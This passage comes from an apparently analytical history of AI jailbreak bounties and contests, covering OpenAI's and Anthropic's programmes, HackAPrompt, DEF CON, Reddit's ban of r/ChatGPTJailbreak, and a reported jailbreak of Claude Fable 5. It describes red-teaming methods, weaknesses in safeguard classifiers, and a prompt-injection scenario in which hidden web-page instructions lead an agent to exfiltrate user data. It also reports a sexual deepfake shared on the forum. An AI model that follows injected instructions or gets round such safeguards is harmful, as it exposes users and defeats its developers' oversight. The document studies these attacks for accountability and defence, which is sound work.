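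OpenAI's wider promise still left some cases unclear. A hobbyist on Reddit might not count as an academic. The later wording doesn't limit safe harbour to academics, but someone who posted a jailbreak as soon as it worked would probably still have violated the policy. OpenAI also wrote in the later copy that it might reward academic research on model safety in "some very limited cases", but it's unclear whether the original rules included this offer. In February 2025, Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* concluded that no major developer yet offered comprehensive protection for outside evaluators.

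### The Safety Bug Bounty of March 2026

On 25 March 2026 OpenAI (2026) opened a second public programme, the Safety Bug Bounty, for problems that could cause real harm but are not conventional security vulnerabilities. Many of these problems involve agents, AI systems that browse the web, read email or take other actions for a user. The programme also rewards people who find ways to evade account bans or extract certain confidential information about OpenAI's models.

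For agents, the main target is prompt injection by a third party. For example, an attacker might hide instructions in a web page that make a user's agent send the user's private data to the attacker. To qualify, the attack must work at least half the time.

General jailbreaks are still out of scope, and OpenAI's 2023 reason for excluding them has more or less become an entry requirement. Each report must describe a problem that OpenAI can address through clear steps. ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse* quoted the company as saying "we cannot reward requests for general product improvements". OpenAI may reward a flaw outside the listed categories, case by case, if it leads directly to user harm and has "actionable, discrete remediation steps".

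Paying for prompt injections doesn't fit well with this reasoning, because they are closely related to jailbreaks. Albert, writing in 2023, treated jailbreaks as one kind of prompt injection. In both, the failure is in the model's learned behavior rather than in a line of code. If prompt injections can qualify for payment, jailbreaks can't have been excluded only because they aren't discrete bugs.

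There are two better explanations. First, a prompt injection has a victim, whereas a person who jailbreaks a chatbot gets the answer they asked for, and any harm depends on what they do next. Second, OpenAI can often make a discrete fix to the product around an agent, such as making it ask the user before it sends anything, even if the model remains as easy to fool. There are fewer ways to add such a check to answers in a chat window, though a classifier that blocks forbidden answers is one.

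OpenAI also gave examples of jailbreaks it would not reward, such as those that produce rude language or information that is easy to find with a search engine. The argument for excluding these, unlike the one in 2023, is that they do too little harm to be worth paying for. That is sensible for most of what people posted on r/ChatGPT, but it doesn't cover a jailbreak that gets dangerous information which isn't easy to find.

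The new programme pays at most $7,500, compared with $100,000 for security flaws under the old one, according to Quinn in *OpenAI Launches AI Safety Bug Bounty*. Average rewards were much closer, at $500 for the first two safety rewards and $590.95 for security rewards over the previous three months. OpenAI had by then rewarded 417 security bugs.

OpenAI raised its security rewards again in November 2026, to as much as $172,000 for exceptional critical flaws, including bonuses, according to *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, 2026). One bonus adds 15% for a demonstration that engineers can reproduce, because it helps them understand and fix the flaw faster.

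In April 2023, Albert guessed that OpenAI would probably never set up a bounty for jailbreaks. He has been right about its public programmes, but OpenAI runs private campaigns, open by application, for the jailbreaks that worry it most. These focus on particular kinds of harm. In July 2026, OpenAI made its biology campaign permanent and doubled the reward for a universal jailbreak to $50,000 (OpenAI, 2026).

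## When did developers begin to pay for jailbreaks, and on what terms?

Anthropic seems to have been the first developer to invite applications from the public and pay for jailbreaks of its own model. It did so in summer 2024, more than a year after OpenAI left jailbreaks out of its bug bounty. Before that, a skilled jailbreaker could find paid work with a developer, as Albert did, or win a prize in a contest. The contests came first. Outside organisers ran them, and contestants mostly had to make the models do harmless things.

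### HackAPrompt

In 2023, more than 2,800 people from over 50 countries took part in HackAPrompt, an online competition in which they tried to make language models disobey their instructions, a task very similar to jailbreaking. OpenAI declined to pay for jailbreaks that year, but it was one of the competition's 13 sponsors, which donated money, credits and books.

*Ignore This Title and HackAPrompt* (Schulhoff, Pinto and colleagues, 2023), written by the organisers and four of the winners, gives the fullest account of the competition. In each of the ten challenges, a model had a job, such as translating English into Spanish, and contestants wrote the text it had to work on. They won if the model printed "I have been PWNED" (hacker slang for being beaten) or revealed a hidden key. The organisers chose these goals because a computer could check them and contestants could win without producing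 anything harmful. Making an application ignore its instructions is closer to prompt injection than to most of the jailbreaks people posted on Reddit, and the paper calls both "prompt hacking".

Each challenge had a difficulty from 1 to 10, and harder challenges and shorter prompts scored more. Success against ChatGPT counted double because it had been the hardest model to fool in trials. In the paper's example, a 500-token prompt that beat ChatGPT on a challenge of difficulty 3 scored 2 × 3 × (10,000 − 500) = 57,000. The organisers ran every entry again on the models' least random settings, so a prompt that had worked only by chance was unlikely to count.

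Contestants solved nine of the ten challenges within a few days, but nobody solved the tenth, which allowed them to type only emojis. They tried 560,161 prompts in the competition's practice area, where 7.7% worked, and formally submitted another 41,596, of which 83.2% worked.

The prizes were worth $37,500 in total. The cash awards listed in the paper add up to $16,500, and much of the rest was credit for sponsors' products. The winning team got $5,000 in cash and $7,000 in credits.

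Schulhoff and colleagues told the sponsors in advance that they would publish the prompts, but they did not give companies a period of private access first. They argued that many working jailbreaks were already online, citing Jailbreak Chat, and that their data contained nothing harmful. The second claim is true of the outputs but less clearly true of the prompts, because the paper also suggests that someone who can make a model print an arbitrary phrase may be able to make it print abuse.

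### The DEF CON event

In August 2023, visitors to DEF CON, a hacker conference in Las Vegas, could attack eight language models provided by AI companies. AI Village, SeedAI and Humane Intelligence ran the event. Mislove (2023), writing on behalf of the White House's science office in *Red-Teaming Large Language Models to Identify Novel AI Risks*, described it as the first public event of its kind.

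About 2,500 people were queuing before the doors opened on the first day. According to the organisers' slides, *Generative Red Team Challenge*, 2,244 people took part over two and a half days and held 17,469 conversations with the models. They included 220 students whom SeedAI had flown in from 18 states. Participants chose among 21 challenges and submitted a conversation for grading when they thought they had succeeded. The graders accepted 2,702 of 6,384 submissions, or about 42%. (The slides give 45.39%, which doesn't match their own counts.)

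The most popular challenge was to make a chatbot reveal a credit card number it was supposed to keep secret. One participant, Ben Bowman, succeeded, according to Michigan Public's *What happens when thousands of hackers try to break AI chatbots* (2023). The second most popular was to make a model get arithmetic wrong, which isn't a jailbreak because the models hadn't been trained to refuse arithmetic. ITPro Today reported that graders accepted 76% of the submissions for faulty maths and 61% of those for invented geography, and that the chatbots were rather hard to trick into breaking their own rules. Participants chose which attempts to submit, so these percentages don't show how often the models failed.

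The organisers' final report came out in 2024, and OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024) reprints its summary. The most successful strategies were hard to tell apart from ordinary prompting. The organisers also released the conversations without saying which company's model had produced each answer. Some of the models had little safety training and others had extra filters, so it's difficult to draw conclusions about safeguards from the combined data. The missing labels probably made it easier for companies to take part, because journalists couldn't report which company's chatbot had done worst.

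Each of the three winners received a $4,500 graphics processor donated by Nvidia. The developers contributed their models, and I think the event was free testing for them.

The organisers changed the format in 2024. *Revisiting AI Red-Teaming* (2024), from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes that year's event as less flashy and more procedural. The event imitated a realistic model evaluation, and participants no longer looked for one-off prompts.

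### Anthropic's first paid programme

Anthropic recruited testers through HackerOne, a company that runs bug bounties, to test a prototype of its classifiers, the separate models that check prompts and answers. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), a paper by the team that built them, gives the details.

About 800 people applied. The application asked about their experience and included open-ended questions, and Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus model graded the answers from 1 to 5 for effort, skill and ethics. Anthropic invited 405 people, mostly those with the highest scores. They included professors, professional bug hunters and some newcomers. The researchers counted 183 as active, meaning they sent at least 15 messages and the classifiers blocked them at least three times.

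The testers had about two months to find one jailbreak that would make Claude 3.5 Sonnet answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic graded each answer as follows:

1. It put the same question to a model without safeguards and turned the answers into a checklist of key information.
2. Another model checked how many items on the list appeared in the tester's answer.
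3. The answer counted if it scored at least half as much as the average answer from the model without safeguards.

Testers earned up to $15,000 per report, depending on how many of the ten questions they got the model to answer. For most of the programme, they could try once more after learning which answers had counted.

Anthropic received 113 reports and paid out $95,000. No report answered all ten questions. The researchers estimated that testers spent 4,720 hours in total, with a range of 3,242 to 7,417, based on when each person sent messages and calibrated against a survey in which 69 testers reported their hours. Average pay was therefore about $20 an hour, with a range of $13 to $29, and people who found nothing earned only $50 for answering the survey.

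The prototype withstood thousands of hours of testing without a universal jailbreak, but this is less impressive than it sounds because it refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude's website. A chatbot that refuses so many harmless requests is easier to defend but useless as a product. On the other hand, the best reports succeeded partly by scoring well on the checklist with answers of little practical help, so the testers probably got less out of the model than their scores suggest.

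One report seemed to contain a universal jailbreak. When the researchers investigated, they found a programming mistake that had let testers receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier flagged an answer.

#### Why only universal jailbreaks?

Sharma and colleagues were worried about a person without scientific training who wanted to make a weapon. Such a person can't tell correct answers from wrong ones and needs specific instructions for many separate steps, so a jailbreak that works for one question helps them very little. "Universal" in these programmes therefore means that a jailbreak works for nearly all questions in one dangerous subject, though it may not work on others.

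The programmer Simon Willison (2025) was disappointed by this goal because he thought a jailbreak for some of the questions would still have revealed worrying gaps. I think he was right about how Anthropic presented the outcome, since readers told that nobody found a universal jailbreak may assume that nobody found much. Nine reports contained answers to more than six of the ten questions at the half-detail standard. But Anthropic paid for partial success, and Sharma and colleagues reported those results. They also combined each tester's reports, since a real attacker could use several jailbreaks. When they required as much detail as the unrestricted model gave, no tester had answered more than six questions.

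### The public challenge of February 2025

On 3 February 2025 Anthropic put a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with the classifiers online for a week and invited anyone to attack it. The challenge had eight levels, each with a question about chemical weapons. At first there was no prize, but on 5 February the company offered $10,000 to the first person to pass all eight levels and $20,000 to the first to do it with a universal jailbreak.

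The classifiers held for five days, but four entrants cleared every level on the sixth and seventh, according to Anthropic's post *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), which has the same title as the paper. The team of Altynbek Ismailov and Salia Asanova used a universal jailbreak. Valen Tagliabue, one of the HackAPrompt winners, was the first to pass all eight levels. Hunter Senft-Grupp had a jailbreak that Anthropic considered borderline universal, and Andres Aldana also finished. Anthropic paid Senft-Grupp and Aldana as well, although they hadn't qualified for either prize, bringing the total to $55,000.

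Anthropic counted 339 participants and about 3,700 hours. Exactly 339 people also passed the first level, so the count may leave out everyone who failed there. By these numbers the average pay was about $15 an hour, but about 335 participants earned nothing.

Anthropic gave two reasons why the classifiers failed within a week when the prototype had lasted two months. An automatic grader told participants at once whether an answer was good enough, whereas a real attacker would have to try the instructions out. Anthropic had also left the classifiers unchanged all week, when in normal use it could have responded to attacks. These are fair points, though testers in the first programme had received some feedback too. The model attacked that week was probably also less strict than the prototype, because Anthropic had by then developed classifiers that refused only 0.38% more ordinary requests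 than Claude did without them. If so, the prototype lasted longer partly because it refused so much.

#### The dispute with Pliny

Pliny refused to compete for the $30,000. Latent Space lists the complaints in its notes to the December 2025 episode: faults in the interface, failures by the automatic judge, changed criteria for success, and data that Anthropic didn't make public.

Anthropic partly conceded the second of these. Its grader had refused to grade about 1% of submissions overall and 10% of those for the fourth question. Anthropic estimated that rerunning the grader would have changed the result for 0.26% of all submissions. Most people whose answers the grader refused resubmitted them, and Anthropic regraded the two participants who had reached the last level but failed there. Nobody else seems to have lost a prize because of the grader, although Anthropic did this check itself.

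The complaint about the interface is harder to judge, because the notes mention "UI bugs" without describing them and Anthropic didn't mention any in its account of the results. It is plausible, given the programming mistake in the first programme, but it's unclear whether any such fault affected who won.

Anthropic changed the contest's terms on the third day by adding prizes. After the contest, it decided which solutions counted as universal, using criteria that it says were in the guidelines. But the added prizes favoured the participants, and the company paid out $25,000 more than it had promised.

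The demand for open data was the most important in the dispute, because it would have applied even if the challenge had run perfectly. Participants had sent more than 300,000 messages, nearly all of them unpaid. Outsiders could have used the data to check Anthropic's grading, and developers who couldn't afford such an event could have trained their own classifiers on it.

Anthropic didn't answer the demand in its published results, but it had an obvious reason to refuse. The collection contained prompts that had just beaten its newest safeguards, along with detailed answers about chemical weapons. HackAPrompt could publish everything because its winning answer was a harmless phrase. Anthropic could perhaps have released the failed prompts, or released the prompts without the answers after retraining its classifiers. It did publish a short description of the kinds of strategy that worked,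 which was enough to warn other developers but not enough to use as training data.

Pliny doesn't seem to have objected to contests in general. When HackAPrompt returned in 2025, it had a track tied to Pliny.

### Later rounds at Anthropic

In May 2025 Anthropic (2025) opened another programme, by invitation only, with rewards of up to $25,000 for a universal jailbreak of unreleased classifiers on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The programme ran until 18 May, and four days later the company moved the participants to a new one for Claude Opus 4. It also began to accept reports of universal jailbreaks that other people had posted on social media and public forums, such as X and Reddit.

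*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of four successive versions of the classifiers, which by then used eight questions. A jailbreak counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of the eight, with at least half the detail an unrestricted model would give. The last column of the table shows how many jailbreaks met that standard on all eight.

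| Classifiers | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Answered all eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older design | 695,000 | 13 | 4 |
| Second version | 226,000 | 2 | 1 |
| Third version | 569,000 | 5 | 0 |
| Newest version | 198,000 | 1 | 0 |

The people who found the four universal jailbreaks for the older design reported spending an average of 27 hours on each. The single universal jailbreak for the second version took 100 hours. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the newest version without finding a universal jailbreak.

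Cunningham and colleagues prefer to compare the number of high-risk vulnerabilities per thousand attempts, which fell from 0.0187 for the older design to 0.0051 for the newest. These rates are based on very few vulnerabilities. If the newest version had been no better than the older design, 198,000 attempts would have turned up between three and four on average, and by my calculation there would still have been about a 12% chance of finding one or none. The classifiers probably did improve, since Anthropic made the later rounds easier for testers by giving them sample questions with the grading checklists, but the bounty results aren't enough to tell by how much.

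Nobody in the bounty found a universal jailbreak for the third version, but experts working outside the bounty did, with a lot of effort and automated tools. A bounty in which nobody wins the top prize therefore shows only that its participants didn't succeed for the money offered in the time allowed.

For the last two versions, Anthropic raised the maximum reward to $35,000, paid more for universal jailbreaks and less for those that answered fewer questions, and added 5% for each especially detailed answer. Willison had wanted the opposite. Anthropic also replaced the credits it had given testers with a free version of the model, partly to prevent misuse. When Cunningham and colleagues counted attempts, they left out anyone whose messages the classifiers rarely blocked, because they assumed some people had joined for the free access.

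### OpenAI's biology campaigns

OpenAI's first private campaign began in July 2025 and covered only ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can carry out tasks on a computer. OpenAI's *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025) offered $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak that used a single prompt in a new chat to get answers to ten questions about biological and chemical risks. The first team to get all ten answers with several prompts would receive $10,000, and OpenAI might pay smaller amounts for partial success.

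OpenAI invited biology red teamers it already trusted and considered applications from others, who had to submit a short record of their work and a 150-word plan. Its *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025), which opened for testing on 16 September, offered the same rewards, but the prompt also had to avoid triggering OpenAI's moderation. This excluded jailbreaks that got an answer but alerted OpenAI. The company could reasonably argue that these were less dangerous because it could then act against the user.

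A third campaign took applications from April to June 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) cut the number of questions to five and covered the model only in Codex Desktop, OpenAI's desktop application for its coding agent. In July OpenAI turned this campaign into the permanent programme with a $50,000 reward, starting with GPT-5.6.

OpenAI's pages about these campaigns don't include results, so there is no equivalent of Anthropic's figures for entrants, hours or successful jailbreaks. Anthropic's figures aren't independent, but other researchers can criticise them. OpenAI may have doubled the reward because nobody had won it, because it found the reports valuable, or because it thought biological misuse had become more likely as its models improved.

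The two companies' rewards also create different incentives. OpenAI promised the full reward only to the first person to succeed, so anyone still working when a rival succeeded could expect little. Anthropic's current programme pays for each new universal jailbreak, on a sliding scale. That should encourage more people to keep looking after the first success, when a developer most needs to know whether other jailbreaks exist.

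### The terms side by side

| Programme | Who could enter | What counted | Secrecy | Payment | Data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HackAPrompt, 2023 | Anyone who registered, in teams of up to four | A set phrase or hidden key | None | $37,500 in prizes, mostly not cash | Public |
| DEF CON, 2023 | Conference visitors | 21 kinds of failure, from bad sums to leaked secrets | None on the released conversations | A $4,500 processor for each of three winners | Released without company labels |
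| Anthropic's public challenge, February 2025 | Anyone | Detailed answers to eight questions on chemical weapons | A request to follow its disclosure policy | $55,000 to four entrants | Anthropic published a summary |
| Anthropic's standing programme, March 2026 | Accepted applicants | Detailed answers to a set of biological questions | Non-disclosure agreement | Up to $35,000 per new universal jailbreak | Anthropic may use, share or publish it indefinitely |
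| OpenAI's biology campaigns, 2025–26 | Invited experts and accepted applicants | One prompt that answers all ten questions, later five | Non-disclosure agreement | $25,000 to the first, $50,000 from July 2026 | Under the agreement; ownership not mentioned in the announcements |

Payments rose as the programmes became more secretive. Participants in Anthropic's standing programme may say publicly that it exists and that they are in it. They may not reveal the questions, who else is taking part, or what they send to Anthropic, and they need permission to reveal a jailbreak even after the company has fixed it. Anthropic alone decides what deserves a reward, and it may publish participants' submissions.

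These terms are poor for people who jailbreak for reputation. The winners of the public challenge were named on Anthropic's website, and HackerOne's *How Anthropic's Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* quoted Asanova on what the event had shown. Later winners may get more money but no public credit for their jailbreaks. Katie Moussouris objected in 2023 that the best researchers won't sign confidentiality agreements when pay isn't guaranteed, and her objection applies to both companies' programmes. Pliny stayed away for this reason, but outsiders can't tell how many other good jailbreakers did.

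The companies have a better case for secrecy here than OpenAI had for the security flaws reported through its 2023 bounty. Publishing a software flaw does little harm once users have installed the fix, but a jailbreak for biological weapons might still work after small changes, on the same model or a competitor's. That risk justifies keeping the prompts and answers secret, but it doesn't obviously justify withholding how many people took part, how long they spent or whether anyone won. Anthropic's papers show that a company can publish those details safely.

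### How a fixed test answers the "discrete bugs" objection

OpenAI had excluded jailbreaks in 2023 because they weren't discrete bugs that an engineer could fix directly. Schulhoff and colleagues made a similar point that year, writing that "you can patch a software bug, but perhaps not a (neural) brain". Without solving this problem, both companies later chose one severe kind of harm, wrote a short list of questions about it, and paid people for jailbreaks that got answers.

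This removes most of the difficulties that Walker would have faced if he had reported DAN for a reward. Reviewers don't have to argue about severity, because the company settled that when it chose the subject. They can also check reports fairly easily. Anthropic's testers had to submit their message IDs so the company could find the exact exchange in its records and grade it again. OpenAI pays the full reward only to the first success, so it doesn't always need to decide whether a reworded prompt is a separate flaw. Anthropic still has to judge whether a jailbreak is "novel", the same problem that the many versions of DAN posed, but on a much smaller scale.

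The test doesn't make a jailbreak easier to fix, but it means payment no longer has to depend on a fix. Anthropic's researchers compared reports of successful attacks on the older design and saw that many exploited the same weakness. One of the classifiers judged Claude's answers without seeing the questions, so they replaced it with one that judges both together. No single tester could have claimed credit for that change, but each had already received a reward for what their jailbreak could do. In 2023, Albert had made a similar proposal, that OpenAI pay for the jailbreaks it used in its own tests.

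It helped that the companies were now testing classifiers as well as refusal training. A report about a classifier is easier to act on than one about the chatbot itself, because a developer can retrain a small separate model on new examples without changing how the chatbot behaves in other conversations. OpenAI's argument was therefore stronger in April 2023 than it would be now.

The narrow test covers very little of what jailbreakers do. A prompt that got detailed help with fraud or hacking, but nothing on biology, would earn nothing from either company's biology programme, although Anthropic later opened a separate reporting programme for its model Claude Fable 5. DAN would have qualified only if it worked on every question on the list, and most people who posted it on Reddit wanted something else.

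## Why did Reddit ban r/ChatGPTJailbreak, and where did its members go?

Most jailbreakers had nothing that Anthropic or OpenAI would pay for, and they kept sharing prompts in public. Many did so on r/ChatGPTJailbreak, which had 229,000 members by late 2025. Reddit banned it on 18 December, leaving only a notice that the community had violated Rule 8 of the sitewide rules, "Don't break the site". Visitors could no longer browse its old prompts and comments.

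The ban surprised members. According to PiunikaWeb, one user complained on X that Reddit had given the community no warning. But ordinary members might not have known about a warning, because Reddit's staff also deal with moderators directly. Reddit reported sending 2,250 messages to explain or enforce its rules for moderators in the second half of 2025. David McCarthy, who led the forum for nearly two years, mentions its "unfortunate demise" in a profile on the course website Maven but doesn't say there whether Reddit had been in touch beforehand.

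### What Rule 8 covers

Before the ban, Reddit's rules prohibited breaking the site or interfering with its normal use. It's hard to see how sharing jailbreaks did either. Members mostly posted text for people to paste into other companies' chatbots, and a prompt that got ChatGPT to write an explicit story had no effect on Reddit.

Reddit later clarified the rule, saying that its spirit hadn't changed but that it wanted to be more explicit about what counted as interference. Automated accounts must register and identify themselves. Software may not keep copies of posts that their authors have deleted, and nobody may collect Reddit's data without permission or use scripts or AI to create accounts in bulk. Jailbreaking isn't among the examples. Reddit may have found a violation of this kind on the forum, such as a network of automated accounts, but it doesn't appear to have said so.

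The ban was also unusual. Between July and December 2025, 76.7% of Reddit's community bans were for spam, and 98.4% of the rest were of unmoderated communities, leaving only about 0.4% for any other cause. McCarthy was still leading r/ChatGPTJailbreak when it closed, so unless Reddit classed the forum as spam, its ban was probably among that 0.4%.

### A deepfake on the forum

That month, the technology magazine WIRED reported on people who used mainstream chatbots to make sexualised pictures of real women. Mwende (2025) summarised its findings in *Tech users exploit Google, OpenAI AI to create bikini deepfakes*. In one case, users in a Reddit thread exchanged prompts and advice for getting sexual images out of Google's Gemini. Mwende doesn't name the subreddit, but it was r/ChatGPTJailbreak. One user posted a photograph of a woman in a sari and asked others to put her in a bikini instead.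 Another replied with a deepfake (a realistic fake image) of her in a bikini.

WIRED alerted Reddit, whose safety team removed the request and the image. A spokesperson told the magazine that "Reddit's sitewide rules prohibit nonconsensual intimate media, including the behavior in question" and that the company had banned the subreddit.

This had a victim, unlike a rude story that someone gets a chatbot to write in private, and all the forum's members could see the picture of her.

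Mwende doesn't say whether WIRED contacted Reddit before or after 18 December. Reddit removed the two posts separately, which suggests that WIRED's message came first. Visitors to a banned subreddit see only the notice, so the safety team would have had little left to take down. But the team could have deleted the posts from Reddit's systems after the ban, for example because the image was still available through a direct link. Mwende's article appeared six days after the ban, which fits either order.

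Even if WIRED's message came first, it may not have been the reason for the ban. In the words Mwende quotes, Reddit's spokesperson mentioned the image and the ban together but didn't say that one had led to the other. Reddit also had a rule against exactly this behaviour, but its notice cited a different one. One request and one reply would normally justify deleting a thread and perhaps banning two accounts, so Reddit presumably thought the whole forum of 229,000 people was the problem. WIRED's description of the thread as a hub for such requests gives some support to that view, but the thread was only one of a great many on the forum.

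Reddit was paying more attention to intimate images at the time. It had begun using a tool called StopNCII to detect them in private chats, and in the second half of 2025 it removed 89.6% more chat messages for this reason than in the previous six months. This is evidence of a general priority, but it doesn't show why Reddit banned this forum.

Closing the forum could do little to stop people making such pictures. WIRED's own limited tests suggested that they didn't need specialist help. Google told the magazine that it prohibits using its tools for sexually explicit content. OpenAI said that earlier in 2025 it had relaxed some restrictions on adult bodies in nonsexual situations, but that it still prohibited altering a person's likeness without consent and banned accounts for explicit deepfakes.

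### Reddit's deals with AI companies

Some users suspected a commercial motive. Reddit has agreements to share its data with companies including OpenAI, and PiunikaWeb reported speculation that "interfering" in Rule 8 meant interfering with these agreements. The suspicion is somewhat plausible, because jailbreaks are written to change how a model behaves, and a model given many Reddit posts might be affected by the ones containing jailbreaks. If Reddit thought its customers would object, it could have seen the forum as bad for business.

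RoboRhythms' *r/ChatGPTJailbreak Banned After Rule 8 Enforcement*, a post on a commentary blog, makes the fullest case that the ban was deliberate. It argues that Reddit let the forum operate openly for years, then closed it suddenly under a rule that didn't fit, without describing any particular harm. It concludes that the ban was meant to discourage people from discussing how weak safeguards are, because AI companies need investors and regulators to believe their models are under control.

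RoboRhythms is right that the rule fits badly, but that doesn't show why Reddit banned the forum. The post doesn't discuss the deepfake, which is a specific harm. It also notes that Reddit's bans mostly enforce the company's own policies and seldom follow government requests. This makes an official order unlikely, but private pressure from an AI company no less likely. There is no known request from OpenAI or anyone else to close the forum.

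The commercial explanation has other weaknesses. People also posted jailbreak prompts on r/ChatGPT and other subreddits, so closing one forum would not have removed the prompts from Reddit's data. An AI company that didn't want to train on jailbreaks could have excluded a subreddit with "Jailbreak" in its name more easily than prompts scattered across the site. OpenAI could also learn from the forum for free, which gave it a reason to want the forum open.

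The deepfake is the better explanation because it is the only one based on something known to have happened on the forum, but it doesn't account for Rule 8.

### X's new terms

PiunikaWeb saw the ban as part of an apparently coordinated effort by large platforms, along with new terms at X and GitHub's removal of some jailbreak collections. X had announced its terms on 16 December, two days before the ban. The timing is the main evidence for coordination, and it's weak. X has a reason to protect its own chatbot, Grok, whereas the forum's members were mostly attacking products that didn't belong to Reddit. At least one jailbreak collection with several hundred stars was also still listed on GitHub in 2026.

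X's new terms took effect on 15 January 2026. In a summary, *Updates to our Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025), X told users that they were responsible for their prompts and the outputs they obtained, and that it had "added additional prohibitions against interfering with the services". The summary didn't mention jailbreaking, but Pliny noticed that the terms did. PiunikaWeb reported that they forbid jailbreaking, prompt engineering and prompt injection aimed at overriding safety controls. The previous terms, from November 2024, had no explicit clause on the subject, according to CryptoSlate's *X claims the right to share your private AI chats with everyone*.

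Unlike Reddit, X wrote a rule that plainly covers jailbreaking, but only of its own services, such as Grok. The rule doesn't obviously prohibit jailbreaking ChatGPT and posting a screenshot on X, which matters to Pliny and others who use X mainly to publicise jailbreaks of other companies' models.

The rule is also broad because it prohibits prompt engineering, which is usually innocent, when the user intends to override a safeguard. A novelist who rewords a request after Grok refuses to write a violent scene arguably breaks the rule. Ordinary users who tried again after a refusal, like those in Grosse and Ebert's survey, would probably be surprised to learn that this could break a contract.

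PiunikaWeb reported that X could terminate accounts for jailbreaking. X's October 2026 terms give it wide discretion to suspend or terminate accounts, according to an automated summary by ConductAtlas, a website that tracks such documents. The terms also set damages of $15,000 for every million posts that someone accesses in a day in violation of the rules. This is aimed at people who collect X's data in bulk, and a person typing prompts into Grok would not come near the threshold.

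Termination under the clause would be a minor nuisance for an anonymous hobbyist with a spare account, but much worse for a well-known jailbreaker like Pliny, whose audience is on X. In October 2026, X extended users' responsibilities to features that act autonomously on their behalf, presumably including AI agents, so a user could be responsible for what an agent did as well as for what they typed.

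### Where members went

Within hours of the ban, PiunikaWeb wrote that Discord servers were filling up with people from Reddit, and that some were moving their prompts to decentralised platforms, which no single company controls. The article gave no numbers or names, and it was published too early to describe more than the first reactions.

Pliny's BASI server gained roughly 13,000 members between December 2025 and May 2026. Even if all of them had come from r/ChatGPTJailbreak, they would have been about 6% of its 229,000 members, and BASI had been growing before the ban. Other members of the forum may have joined smaller servers, but most probably didn't join another jailbreaking community, since many had probably done no more than read the forum or copy a prompt.

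No subreddit seems to have become the forum's recognised successor. A new one would have had to build its own audience, and Reddit hadn't explained which posts had broken its rules. People could still discuss jailbreaks in general subreddits, but they no longer had a single place on Reddit to look for them. Discord was a poor replacement because its chats were unsearchable.

McCarthy moved into teaching and is now Maven's first instructor to specialise in jailbreaking, offering some lessons for free. McCarthy's profile distinguishes jailbreakers, who attack AI for "reasons too numerous to count", from red teamers, who do it professionally to fix AI, and presents a jailbreaking background as an advantage for working with red teamers. Albert had made a similar move in 2023.

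### The view from threat-intelligence firms

Other evidence about where jailbreakers gathered in 2026 comes mostly from threat-intelligence firms, which monitor criminals and other attackers online and sell their findings to organisations that want protection. A report from one such firm, Open Measures, described separate roles for 4chan, Discord, Telegram and X. Its author, Ryan Aliapoulios, told IT Brew that jailbreaking had grown from "a niche community interest" into an ecosystem with its own division of labour.

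The firm specialises in searching for attackers across platforms, and Aliapoulios said it tries to pay more attention to "fringe communities on fringe platforms". IT Brew's article gives no counts of posts, accounts or sales, so it doesn't show how sharply the platforms' roles differ or when those differences appeared. Aliapoulios called his description of X as the place for promotion "more a subjective interpretation than a data one". He based it on posts there often linking to Discord or other places where people are working on new techniques.

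Reddit has no role in this scheme. The ban could explain that, but so could the firm's interest in fringe platforms, since Reddit is one of the most popular sites in the world. We can't tell which without a similar survey from before December 2025. The scheme also doesn't show that r/ChatGPTJailbreak's former members took any of these jobs, and people who sell jailbreaks to criminals may never have had much contact with people who wanted a chatbot to write erotica.

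The claim that people sell jailbreaks on Telegram has the best support from other sources, although IT Brew's own example was of someone selling stolen company data there. ZeroFox's June 2026 *Flash Report* describes jailbreaks for Anthropic's models, including Claude Opus 4.8, being offered on a Telegram channel. ZeroFox calls the jailbreaks it saw discussed "alleged", and the offers don't show that the jailbreaks worked or that anybody bought them.

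In *New Bitsight Research Shows AI Abuse Is Moving Beyond the Jailbreak Prompt*, Stevens reported that the security company Bitsight, which monitored jailbreaking activity from July 2025 to July 2026, found it on forums, in GitHub collections, Telegram channels, direct messages and marketplace-like conversations. Stevens also noted that much of the early material was unverified and often didn't work. Bitsight and Open Measures both list Telegram, but Bitsight also lists GitHub and doesn't name 4chan or Discord. Each firm can report only on the places it monitors, and the private Discord servers that former Reddit users were most likely to join are among the hardest to monitor.

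## How did a jailbreak lead to the suspension of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026?

On 12 June 2026, the US government barred foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had released three days earlier, after researchers at Amazon reportedly bypassed the model's safeguards. Anthropic couldn't tell which of its users were foreign, so it suspended the model for everyone until 1 July.

The evidence points to Amazon's private report as the cause of the suspension, although some commentary has blamed Pliny, the founder of the BASI server. Two days before the order, Pliny had also publicly claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5.

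### Pliny's public claim

On Tuesday 9 June Anthropic released two versions of the same model. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Mythos 5 was better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Only a few partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defensive cybersecurity, could use it. Fable 5 was open to the public and had much stronger safeguards. Those safeguards were almost all that kept its users from the abilities of Mythos 5, so a serious jailbreak of Fable 5 could have done far more harm than DAN did.

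To prepare for attacks, Anthropic doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on safeguards in the month before the launch. It combined refusal training with classifiers and monitored use for patterns of misuse. When a classifier flagged a request, the older and less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead. Anthropic also began keeping customers' Fable data for 30 days so that it could investigate jailbreaks, though it admitted that this change had real drawbacks with customers. Testers, including the US and British governments, attacked the safeguards for thousands of hours without finding a universal jailbreak, but Anthropic said at the launch that somebody would probably find one eventually.

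On 10 June Pliny wrote on X that they had "liberated" Fable 5. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reported that Pliny posted screenshots of answers on sensitive subjects, including cybersecurity and chemistry. Pliny also released what they said was the model's system prompt, the hidden instructions a developer gives a model before a conversation starts. The system prompt was the least important of these disclosures because Anthropic publishes its system prompts.

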